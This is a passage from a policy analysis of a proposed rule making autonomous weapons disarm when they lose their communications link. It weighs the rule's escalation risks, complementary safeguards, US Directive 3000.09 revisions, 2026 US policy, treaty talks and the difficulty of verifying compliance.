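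The reply limits how much danger the rule can add. In the earlier example of a war with ten dangerous faults, where all the inputs are invented, the rule reduced the risk of nuclear war by about 0.29 percentage points if the link was down in 30 per cent of the faults (q = 0.3), and by about 0.1 points if it was down in 10 per cent (q = 0.1). The rule could also make an attack on shared communications more likely. The largest increase in that probability at which the rule is still worth having equals the reduction in risk divided by the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear war.

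| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | Largest acceptable rise if q = 0.3 | Largest acceptable rise if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 5% | 6 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

If an enemy would attack shared communications in 95 per cent of wars even without the rule, the rule can raise that figure by at most 5 points. A 5-point rise would be acceptable in the first row for either value of q. It would be acceptable in the second row only if q was 0.3, and too large in the third row for either value.

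The rule could also lead an enemy to attack earlier, while leaders were still trying to settle the crisis, or to hit ten satellites instead of two. If this raised the chance of nuclear war from 1 to 1.5 per cent in the 95 per cent of wars where the attack would have happened anyway, that alone would add about 0.48 percentage points of risk, more than the rule prevents for either value of q.

Today's incentives to cut communications may also be a poor guide to the future. As more weapons become able to work without a link, cutting communications will achieve less, and enemies may gradually lose interest in doing it. A shutdown rule would stop that decline. Compared with a future without the rule, in which many weapons no longer need their links, it might therefore add a good deal to the incentive.

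There is therefore good evidence that communications are already targets, but none on how much the rule would add to the incentive to attack them. A wargame like Schneider's could provide some evidence if some teams had weapons that shut down when they lost their link and others had weapons that carried on. Analysts would need to record when each team attacked communications and which systems it targeted.

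### Would separate links help?

If nuclear and conventional forces used different satellites and transmitters, an enemy could cut off drones without disrupting communications with nuclear forces. The victim could confirm this by checking that its own nuclear links still worked, so it would not have to trust the attacker's word.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a journal article on how network structure affects escalation, argues that keeping a nuclear network separate makes a deliberate attack on it more tempting, because the attacker can be surer of what it is hitting. The temptation is strongest when the network depends on a few large hubs. A separate network made of many small nodes with several routes between them is the hardest to disable, but it is also the least efficient and the most expensive.

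This is a problem if the enemy wants to disable nuclear forces. An enemy that only wants to stop drones has no reason to attack a separate nuclear network, so separating the networks would still address the main objection to the rule. The article's argument is theoretical and concerns cyber-attacks, so it doesn't establish how large either effect would be.

Governments may not want to give their drones and nuclear forces separate communications links, partly because of the cost. An enemy afraid of nuclear escalation might also spare a satellite that it knew nuclear forces were using, but it could attack one used only by drones with less fear. A state that cared most about keeping its drones active might therefore prefer to have them share a satellite with nuclear forces and accept the greater nuclear risk.

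As a simpler first step, a government could keep the signals that reset lost-link timers off any satellite that nuclear forces depend on. This would stop the rule from increasing entanglement, though it would not undo what already exists.

### Would a claim of accident be more credible?

A widely known fail-safe might help the owner of a stray weapon explain the incident to the other side. If the owner's drones were known to disarm when they lost contact, it could warn the other side that it had lost three and that they were coming down. Soldiers who then found an intact drone with a disarmed warhead would have physical evidence for the claim.

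The fail-safe could have the opposite effect if a drone did hit something. The victim might reason that a faulty drone would have shut down, so someone must have ordered the attack. Suppose that half of all strikes on nuclear forces would be accidents without the rule, and that the rule prevents 44 per cent of those accidents, as in one of the earlier examples. Deliberate strikes would then make up 64 per cent of the strikes that still happened. A government that knew this would be right to give somewhat less weight to a claim that a strike was an accident.

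Governments could reduce this problem by acknowledging that the fail-safe misses many software faults. A government that had advertised it as a guarantee against accidents would struggle to explain a faulty strike during a crisis.

No experiment seems to have tested how a known fail-safe affects whether people believe a claim that a strike was accidental. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving officials the same account of a stray strike and telling only some of them that the weapon had a lost-link fail-safe. Until someone does, this is the weakest of the replies, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

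## Which other safeguards cover the faults it misses?

Other safeguards have to catch the mistakes a weapon makes while its link is working. Four need no live link: limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack, stored exclusion zones around nuclear sites, restriction to targets a person chose before launch, and a policy of keeping autonomous weapons out of counterforce missions.

These safeguards would have very different effects in the following case. A loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, is searching for air-defence vehicles. A jammer cuts its communications link when the munition is 40 km from a mobile nuclear missile unit. The munition keeps flying towards the unit at 50 m/s, and its classifier (the software that identifies objects in the camera's images) misidentifies a missile launcher as an air-defence vehicle.

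The flight takes about 13 minutes. A lost-link fail-safe with a three-minute timeout would disarm the munition after 9 km, well short of the launcher. With the 20-minute timeout that an armed force might prefer under heavy jamming, the munition would reach the launcher before the fail-safe could disarm it. Without the jammer, the fail-safe would not trigger at all.

### Limits on area and time

Before launch, planners load a boundary and an expiry time into the munition, which disarms when it crosses the boundary or the time runs out. U.S. Department of Defense policy calls for such limits. They work whether or not the communications link is working, and they stop a weapon that strays or stays in the air too long, but they don't prevent a mistake inside the permitted area.

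If planners had kept the munition within 25 km of where it lost its link, it could not have reached the missile unit, but a 50 km limit would have let it through. The time limit would have helped only if it had almost run out. With 10 minutes left, the munition could have flown 30 km, and with half an hour left, 90 km.

The launcher might also drive into the permitted area. If launchers are scattered at random with density ρ and drive at speed v for a fraction f of the time, the average number inside a circle of radius r at some point during a mission of length T is roughly

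ρ(πr² + 2rvfT).

The first term counts launchers present at the start, and the second counts those that drive in later. The table uses invented figures of one launcher per 1,000 square kilometres, with each launcher driving at 40 km/h for a tenth of the time.

| Radius of permitted area | Chance that it contains a launcher during 1 hour | During 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 11% | 43% |
| 10 km | 33% | 72% |
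| 25 km | 89% | 99% |

These are the chances that a launcher comes within the permitted area, not that the munition attacks it. Tight limits help, but a 5 km circle has only a twenty-fifth the area of a 25 km circle, so the munition would also find far fewer of the vehicles it is meant to destroy.

A boundary depends on navigation, which an enemy can jam or spoof. If spoofing shifted its estimated position by 20 km, the munition could reach the missile unit while its software still placed it inside the 25 km circle. The time limit needs only a working clock, so jamming doesn't affect it.

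A time limit is also useful when fighting stops. In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warn that leaders who agree on a ceasefire can't recall autonomous weapons that have lost their communications links, so attacks might continue and undermine the truce. If every weapon expired after two hours, the leaders would at least know when the last one would stop.

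### Exclusion zones around nuclear sites

A weapon could carry a map of nuclear sites and keep its own warhead from firing within a set zone around each one. This would prevent some mistakes that the lost-link fail-safe misses. In the earlier Kaliningrad scenario, a zone around the early-warning radar would have prevented the strike even with the link working, provided planners knew it was an early-warning radar.

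The check should be a small program separate from the classifier. Shanahan (2025), a general who headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced AI agents will be far harder than directing them towards specific tasks. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is about software in and around nuclear command, not drones, but his concern is a good reason not to rely on a trained model to obey a list of forbidden places.

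Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, note that rules-based software performs reliably under well-defined conditions but fails when it meets a condition for which nobody wrote a rule. For example, if a mobile launcher were parked outside every zone on the loitering munition's map, the munition would attack it, whether or not its link was working.

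Planners can't fix this by adding the launchers to the map. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker who knows where a launcher is still needs time to pass on the information and strike, and by then the launcher will have moved. A map of launchers would go out of date for the same reason, and a jammed munition couldn't receive an updated one. A state that could keep the map current would also be much closer to being able to destroy the launchers, which would alarm its adversary more than the occasional stray munition. The same is true of missile submarines.

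Planners could instead exclude the whole region where launchers patrol. That would have stopped the munition in the example, but it would also protect every air-defence vehicle in the region and give the enemy a reason to move more of them there.

Zones also have to allow for navigation errors. If the weapon's position may be wrong by 1 km, a site 2 km in radius needs a zone 3 km in radius, which covers 28 square kilometres. If spoofing could shift the position by 20 km, the zone would need a radius of 22 km and cover about 1,520 square kilometres. In 2021, Hruby and Miller listed controlling a route without satellite navigation among the unsolved problems. The camera-based navigation that some drones in Ukraine use should help, at least in clear weather over distinctive ground. A weapon could also disarm whenever its camera and satellite positions disagreed, although this would give the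 enemy another way to disable it.

Finally, an adversary that recovered a munition and read the map in its memory could learn which of its own hidden sites the other side had found. Planners could add false zones to mislead the adversary, or leave out the most sensitive sites they had found, but then the weapon could attack the omitted sites.

### Targets that a person chooses before launch

Under this restriction, an officer picks a particular air-defence vehicle from a recent surveillance picture. The munition may attack only an object that matches the picture and lies within, say, 500 metres of where the vehicle was. It would not attack a launcher 40 km away, with or without a communications link. At the invented density used above, the chance of a launcher being within 500 metres of the chosen vehicle is less than 0.1 per cent. That chance would be much higher if the vehicle was there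 to protect the missile unit.

The officer can still choose the wrong target, as the West Point cadets sometimes did even with clear pictures. A planner may have hours and can consult colleagues, which should help, but not with a missile like the DF-26, which looks the same whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. The choice can also go out of date. If the air-defence vehicle leaves and a similar-looking launcher parks in its place, the munition may mistake the launcher for its target.

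The restriction's main weakness is that, as a general rule, it would allow only semi-autonomous weapons. Most of the homing drones in Ukraine would comply, but a munition designed to search for vehicles that nobody has located could not be used for that purpose.

### No autonomous weapons in counterforce missions

Commanders would apply the Arms Control Association's proposed restriction when assigning missions, so it would not depend on a device in the weapon. The restriction would reduce the number of autonomous weapons operating near nuclear forces and prevent decision-support software from sending one against those forces by mistake.

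The policy would not have saved the launcher, because the munition was on a conventional mission against air defences and came across the missile unit by accident. The policy also would not stop any other weapon that strayed, whether or not its communications link was working.

Commanders may also find it hard to say which missions count. Destroying air defences can be the first step in an attack on the missiles behind them. Command systems are even harder to classify. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. He adds that the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. American planners who wanted to avoid an adversary's NC3 might not recognise all of it.

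### Combining the safeguards

Each safeguard covers different faults, as the table shows. In every row except the last, the weapon is on an ordinary conventional mission.

| Fault | Lost-link fail-safe | Area and time limits | Exclusion zones | Target chosen before launch | No counterforce missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes a fixed nuclear radar for another target | If the link is down | If it is outside the area | Usually stop it | Usually stops it | No effect |
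| Mistakes a mobile launcher for another target | If the link is down | If it is outside the area | Rarely stop it | Usually stops it | No effect |
| Flies to the wrong place because of false navigation | If the link is down | If the time runs out | Unreliable | Sometimes stops it | No effect |
| Software orders an attack on nuclear forces | Almost never stops it | No effect | At known fixed sites | If the person notices | Usually stops it |

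Adding another safeguard changes how much the lost-link fail-safe is worth. In an earlier example, the link was down in 30 per cent of dangerous faults, operators stopped half of the others, and the fail-safe prevented 28.5 strikes per 100 faults. If another safeguard stopped 60 per cent of strikes regardless of the link, the fail-safe would prevent only 11.4 additional strikes per 100 faults. The extra nuclear risk a government could accept in return for the fail-safe would also fall by 60 per cent.

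The fail-safe adds more if the other safeguard tends to fail when the link does. Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as communications, so exclusion zones might stop 80 per cent of strikes when the link is up but only 20 per cent when it is down. Zones alone would then leave 31 strikes per 100 faults, and adding the fail-safe would cut that to about 8. The fail-safe is therefore more useful alongside zones and boundaries than alongside targets chosen in advance.

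### What states can do together

If a faulty weapon hits nuclear forces anyway, its owner has to convince the other side that it was an accident. In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to make this easier. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by US and Soviet ships and set up regular consultation.

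The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet another country's forces. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas and might use a hotline when something went wrong. Outsiders can see whether a drone follows the rules even though they can't inspect its software. One rule would allow autonomous vehicles to fire only if someone fires at them first, so none would start the shooting if every state followed it. In a war, though, no armed force would send out loitering munitions under that rule.

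Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. A state would have an incentive to use false markings, and even markings made in good faith could mislead, because operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems.

They also proposed putting some areas off limits to autonomous systems. They expected this to be hardest in the places where it matters most, because a government that withdrew its drones from disputed territory might seem to weaken its claim. This objection is weaker for missile bases deep inside a country. If each state named the areas around its own bases, the other side's exclusion maps would no longer reveal any secrets, though the weapons would still need reliable navigation to stay out.

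Similar agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents had continued as of 2021. Agreements between India and China did not prevent fighting on their border in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced deaths, because both sides mostly avoided firearms. Horowitz now thinks the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

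He expects an autonomous incidents agreement to work best in peacetime. It is difficult to show that a software failure was an accident, and the other side can't see how autonomous a weapon was. The owner of the loitering munition could hand over a log in which the classifier had labelled the launcher an air-defence vehicle. But the victim would have to believe the log was genuine, and handing it over would reveal how the owner's target recognition works.

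The owner could also use a hotline to warn the enemy before the strike. With a three-minute timeout, it would learn of the lost contact about 10 minutes before the munition reached the launcher. But a warning would help the enemy shoot the munition down and would confirm that the jamming had worked. At the jamming rate Jajcay's team met in Ukraine, the owner would have to make about 31 calls for every 100 weapons it launched, nearly all of them about weapons that had no fault. Nor does a hotline guarantee a quick public explanation. India and Pakistan had a hotline before the BrahMos accident in 2022, and India still took two days to explain the accident publicly.

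The United States and China have since begun to build something similar. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the AI channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

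It isn't clear that a stray drone would count as an AI incident. Before the two presidents met that month, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking how the text would define an incident and who would answer on each side. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed AI agents that break into computer systems. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. News of a faulty munition would come from an armed force, not a company. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. For a strike on a radar or launcher, the military crisis line may be the better route, if officers on both sides know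 in advance to use it.

After the November meeting, Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not yet decided which actions count as major. An attack by one loitering munition on a target its software classifies as an air-defence vehicle probably wouldn't count.

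## What do present rules require, and could this one be agreed and verified?

The United States had a written rule restricting what some armed drones could do when their communications failed, but dropped it in 2023. Neither the old policy nor the new one required a weapon to switch itself off, so Klare and Liang's proposal would be a real change even for the country that has published the most detailed policy.

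### What the Pentagon dropped in 2023

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost. The weapons could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. For example, a drone that lost its link on the way to a particular tank could finish the attack, but if the tank had gone, it couldn't look for another.

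This limited which targets a weapon could attack after losing its link but left the warhead armed, so it was much narrower than a shutdown rule. A weapon that fell outside the policy could still be allowed if three senior officials approved it before development and again before it entered service. In practice, the sentence helped determine which drones could skip that review.

The 2023 version omits the sentence, but another provision partly serves the same purpose. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's current rules, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would normally need the review.

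The two provisions differ most when something goes wrong. The 2012 provision required designers to prevent a drone from selecting new targets for any reason after it lost its link. The 2023 provision depends on what the designers intend. If a software error made a drone start selecting targets when its link failed, only the general requirement to minimise failures would apply. Careful designers would probably test for this anyway, but the directive no longer specifically requires it.

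The 2012 version of the directive required weapons to complete an attack within the time their commander intended, and otherwise to end it or seek operator input. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and other constraints. A weapon without a communications link can't get operator input, so it has to end the attack once it passes those limits. Within them, it may keep searching and attacking without supervision. The directive doesn't specify whether a weapon that has ended an attack should disarm, land or keep circling.

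| Situation | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Klare and Liang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous drone loses its link on the way to a chosen target | May attack | May attack | Probably doesn't apply |
| Designers want a drone to find new targets after losing its link | Usually needs senior approval | Usually needs senior approval | Drone must switch off |
| An approved autonomous weapon loses its link within its limits | May attack | May attack | Must switch off |
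| The same weapon then leaves its permitted area | No specific rule | Must end the attack | Would already be off |

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. He also said the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the revision seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into service. Both could be right, because clearer procedures can speed up approvals without lowering the standard.

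The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement" covered force that damaged something operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition refers to force used against such a thing. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording leaves out unintended damage from a strike on the intended target, which could matter where nuclear and conventional equipment share a site. For example, a drone might destroy the air-defence radar it was sent to destroy, and the blast might cut a cable to a nuclear command post next door. The difference between the definitions may be small, because both include unacceptable collateral damage and a Pentagon official told civil society groups that the aim was to broaden the definition.

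### Gaps that a lost-link rule would fill

The 2023 directive exempts some operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review, including those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against other machines and equipment. If the link is lost, operators can't stop these weapons. The directive doesn't specify whether the weapons may then keep firing, but a lost-link rule would. Without one, an uncrewed patrol boat outside a submarine base could lose contact and still fire on a vessel it had wrongly classified as a threat.

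A rule that covered only weapons would leave out the reconnaissance drones that Klare and Liang expect would alarm an adversary. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, and it doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which Human Rights Watch notes has used armed drones.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, and a war with another nuclear power would surely count as one. The weapon would still need limits on time and area, but senior officials would not have checked that it obeys them.

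Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The department was still sharing little information in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The department may already require lost-link fail-safes on some weapons, or it may have approved weapons that keep fighting without a link.

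### US policy in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December the Pentagon did not seem to have published a new version, though it could have issued one without making it public.

The memorandum also requires an annual review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Previously, the department had to update or cancel its directives within ten years. An annual review would let officials add a lost-link rule as soon as they had evidence for it, and remove it just as quickly.

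Such a rule would be awkward to reconcile with the memorandum, which requires national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that US forces depend on, or to disable or degrade it. If weapons shut down when they lose their link, an adversary with good jammers has roughly that capability. The clause was probably aimed at software suppliers, because the memorandum elsewhere criticises dependence on single vendors. But it also covers adversaries, and the updated directive has to be consistent with it.

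The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either once a weapon has lost its link. Officials could therefore cite the memorandum for or against a fail-safe. Links that are very hard to jam could satisfy both requirements, but only while they kept working.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of rapidly updating the existing directive. Gallego (2026) described the directive as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow for termination. He asked what would reduce the risk if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgement. Termination here refers to the ability to stop a weapon, which an operator can't use without a communications link.

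The Pentagon has also begun to plan for weapons with less supervision. In April 2026 it approved a new doctrine on choosing targets, which it has not released. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. A human currently starts each action, but the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

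A lost-link rule would suit weapons that humans monitor, since monitoring needs a link anyway, but it would defeat the purpose of a completely autonomous weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. These passages come from a chapter about the future, so they don't establish that the Pentagon has decided to build completely autonomous weapons.

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be "in the loop". It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could arguably exercise by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit before launch. However, one official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities.

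The definitions may change as well. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The CSIS proposal would treat the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would bring decision-support software under the directive, which could help with the wrong orders that a lost-link fail-safe doesn't catch. But it would complicate the fail-safe, because a drone could be in contact with software at headquarters while no human was in contact with either.

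### Who would keep the records?

Armed forces would need records of lost links and malfunctions to find out whether the rule works. For a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials for three of the 10 projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

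Even if the 10 projects were a random sample, the true share could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when not knowing is more excusable. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage monitoring but don't have the force of an instruction. In 2023 the division that helps to teach them was authorised to hire 10 people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

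The rule works only if an operator supervises each attack live. Checking whether it has worked requires long-term records, which come from monitoring the project after deployment. A team could do either without the other.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command might make common standards easier to set. Hegseth announced it in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set target dates of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

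Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The law firm Greenberg Traurig disagrees, arguing in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create the command and then notify Congress, but may need legislation to give it the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants.

The office preparing the command can already influence which tests drones undergo and what the services buy, so it could ask for the same fail-safe timer in every drone. But its approved mission emphasises cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means spending less on weapons than the enemy loses or spends to stop them. A shutdown rule would work against that aim by raising the cost of each successful attack wherever jamming was heavy.

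### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Amended Protocol II limits how long scattered mines may stay active. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, members gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, A News reported. The instrument could become a binding protocol or something weaker.

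The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier, in a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

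The Convention works by consensus, so a few members can block an agreement despite the support of 163 states. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the objectors, but it would do little to prevent nuclear escalation if the objectors included the countries most likely to send autonomous weapons near each other's nuclear forces. Human Rights Watch listed the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries investing heavily in the technology.

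Supporters of a treaty also have other priorities. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes the growing demand for regulation or a ban to ethical concerns. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone that attacks radars might fall only under the restrictions. Negotiators could add a lost-link rule to those restrictions, but a government mainly worried about machines killing civilians might prefer to push for something else.

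As of 2023, the United States opposed negotiating new international law and argued for voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct had won little support. It had also objected repeatedly to the word "control" in the talks, according to Human Rights Watch, and the Pentagon removed several references to control from the 2023 directive. An official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement.

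Whether states could agree on this rule depends largely on whether the law requires human judgement or continuous human control. If it requires human judgement, a commander may be able to satisfy it before launch, and losing the link afterwards would not break any rule. If it requires continuous human control, losing contact would immediately violate it. Human Rights Watch and its allies ask for "meaningful human control", which lies somewhere between the two. Some governments might think that tight limits on area, time and targets are enough to make control meaningful, while others would insist on a working link.

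A compromise that banned only weapons nobody can terminate might attract more support, but it could still allow a drone that goes on attacking when jammed. Operators can terminate that drone's attack while its radio works, and negotiators might treat that as sufficient. To achieve what Klare and Liang want, the text would have to require a weapon to become harmless whenever its operators lose the ability to stop it, and set a maximum timeout. Without that maximum, a government could comply with a fail-safe that waited until the weapon ran out of fuel.

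States have agreed before to rules that require weapons to disable themselves, for drifting mines in 1907 and scattered land mines in 1996. Armed forces could accept those rules more easily than a rule that disables autonomous weapons when communications are lost, because an enemy can't switch off a minefield by jamming it.

An agreement among only the nuclear-armed states would cover the most worrying weapons. It could also apply only to autonomous weapons operating near another member's nuclear bases. That would restrict armed forces much less than a rule for every battlefield, but it would do little to protect mobile launchers away from their bases. An agreement among nuclear-armed states also wouldn't bind a country like Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and has attacked Russian bombers and warning radars.

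### Why a fail-safe is hard to verify

A government that signed such an agreement would want to know whether the others were complying. Inspectors who found a fail-safe in one drone would still have to establish that it worked even when the targeting software had failed, that the other drones had it too, and that it would stay on during a war.

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their launch tubes, but they can't see a drone's code from the outside, and a technician can change it without leaving any visible mark. Two drones that look identical could run different programs, one that disarms the warhead after three minutes without contact and one that ignores the timer.

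The present US directive makes verification harder, for good reasons. The U.S. Department of Defense requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This also means that the software could change within days of an inspector approving it. The department requires further testing after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, but it does this testing itself. Weapons must also have protection against tampering and cyber-attack, which would hinder a foreign inspector.

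### Demonstrations

In the simplest check, inspectors would pick drones at random, have the owner fly them at a target with inert warheads, and cut the link. By the same arithmetic as for scattered land mines, inspectors who saw no failures in about 300 tests could be fairly sure that fewer than 1 per cent of the drones lacked a working fail-safe. The number of tests needed would be nearly the same for 10,000 drones as for a million. It would be harder to make sure that the owner had declared all of them, because small drones are easy to hide.

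Random testing is good at finding defects and at catching an owner who has left the fail-safe out of some drones to save money, but it is poor at catching deliberate evasion. If every drone had a secret wartime setting that turned the fail-safe off, all 300 would still pass. The software could also detect a test range from the drone's position or its inert warhead, and enable the fail-safe only there.

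Demonstrations could still be worthwhile. A government would learn whether its own fail-safes worked, and the other side would see that the technology existed and what it looked like in flight. Officers who had watched a drone disarm and turn away would be a little more likely to recognise the same behaviour in a crisis.

### Hardware interlocks

The fail-safe would be easier to inspect if it were a separate timer and the warhead couldn't fire without the timer's permission signal. An inspector could trace the wiring from the timer to the firing circuit, cut the communications link and measure whether the signal stopped. The timer's program might be only a few hundred lines long, short enough for experts to check completely, which nobody can do with a large image-recognition model. The owner wouldn't have to reveal how the drone recognises targets.

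Inspectors could then seal the timer and the firing circuit together so that opening them would leave a trace. They would also have to check for a second route to the detonator. That is feasible for one drone on a workbench, but the owner might object that the inspection would reveal how to disable its warheads.

The seal would help only while inspectors could return to check it. In a war, technicians could break the seals and bypass the timers. If each drone took five minutes, 100 technicians could convert 10,000 drones in a little over eight hours. Moulding the timer and detonator into one block would slow them down, because they would have to replace the whole part. An interlock can't prevent evasion, but it can make evasion slower and more visible than a software update, which could reach every drone overnight.

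An adversary might notice the work at storage sites or see the owner buying replacement parts. That could provide some warning, but the adversary might also take it as a sign of a coming attack.

### Timeouts and secrecy

A verifiable rule has to set a maximum timeout so that inspectors have something to check the timer against. But if the published maximum were three minutes, every enemy would know that three minutes of continuous jamming is enough to disable a compliant weapon. Owners could keep their actual settings secret as long as they were below the limit, but they would have to either trust inspectors not to pass on what they measured or let them see only whether the timer expired before the limit.

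Test equipment that reported only a pass or a fail would keep the exact setting secret. But both sides would have to trust the equipment, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

### Examining recovered weapons

War produces evidence that peacetime inspectors can't get. Armies already take apart the drones they capture, and an intact drone with a disarmed warhead would be good evidence that its fail-safe had worked at least once. Investigators might find a bypassed timer, which would be strong evidence of cheating. Encrypted memory or a bad crash could make it impossible to tell whether the fail-safe had worked or been bypassed.

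Investigators who examine recovered drones would underestimate how many had a disabled fail-safe, because a drone that keeps going and hits something tends to destroy the evidence. Suppose an armed force launches 1,000 autonomous drones after turning off the fail-safe in half of them, and jamming cuts every link. The 500 drones with a working fail-safe disarm and come down, and the other side recovers 450 of them. Of the 500 that keep going, 375 hit something and explode, and the other side recovers about half of the 125 that miss. Only about 12 per cent of the recovered drones would have a disabled fail-safe, compared with 50 per cent of those launched. These numbers are invented, but the bias would be similar in any war.

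An enemy could also watch what drones do when it jams them. If many kept attacking, the enemy would have reason to suspect cheating. But those drones might be semi-autonomous weapons heading for targets that people had chosen, or have a backup link that the jammers didn't reach. Crashes wouldn't prove compliance either, because ordinary radio-controlled drones also crash when jammed.

All this evidence would arrive after the fighting had started. It might help governments decide whether to renew an agreement, but it couldn't reassure a leader who had to judge within minutes whether a strike was an accident.

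### What could work without inspectors

Verification matters most when a state gains a lot by cheating. In a war with heavy jamming, cheating brings a large advantage, because a drone that ignores the rule can keep fighting after it loses communications. The advantage is much smaller in peacetime or early in a crisis, when neither side is jamming on a large scale and the fail-safe rarely shuts down a working drone. Each government would also have its own reason to leave the fail-safe on, because neither wants a stray weapon to start a war.

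Governments could therefore agree on a lost-link rule for patrols, exercises and crises, with no inspections beyond an occasional demonstration. The United States could also adopt one alone by restoring the sentence it deleted in 2023, extending it to autonomous weapons and requiring them to disarm. It would lose little if others didn't follow, provided the rule allowed commanders to openly turn off the fail-safe once fighting began.

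The wartime exception would remove the protection during a large conventional war, when leaders would be least likely to believe a faulty strike was an accident. Extending the rule into wartime would require each side to accept weapons that its enemy could switch off, with no reliable way to check that the enemy had done the same.
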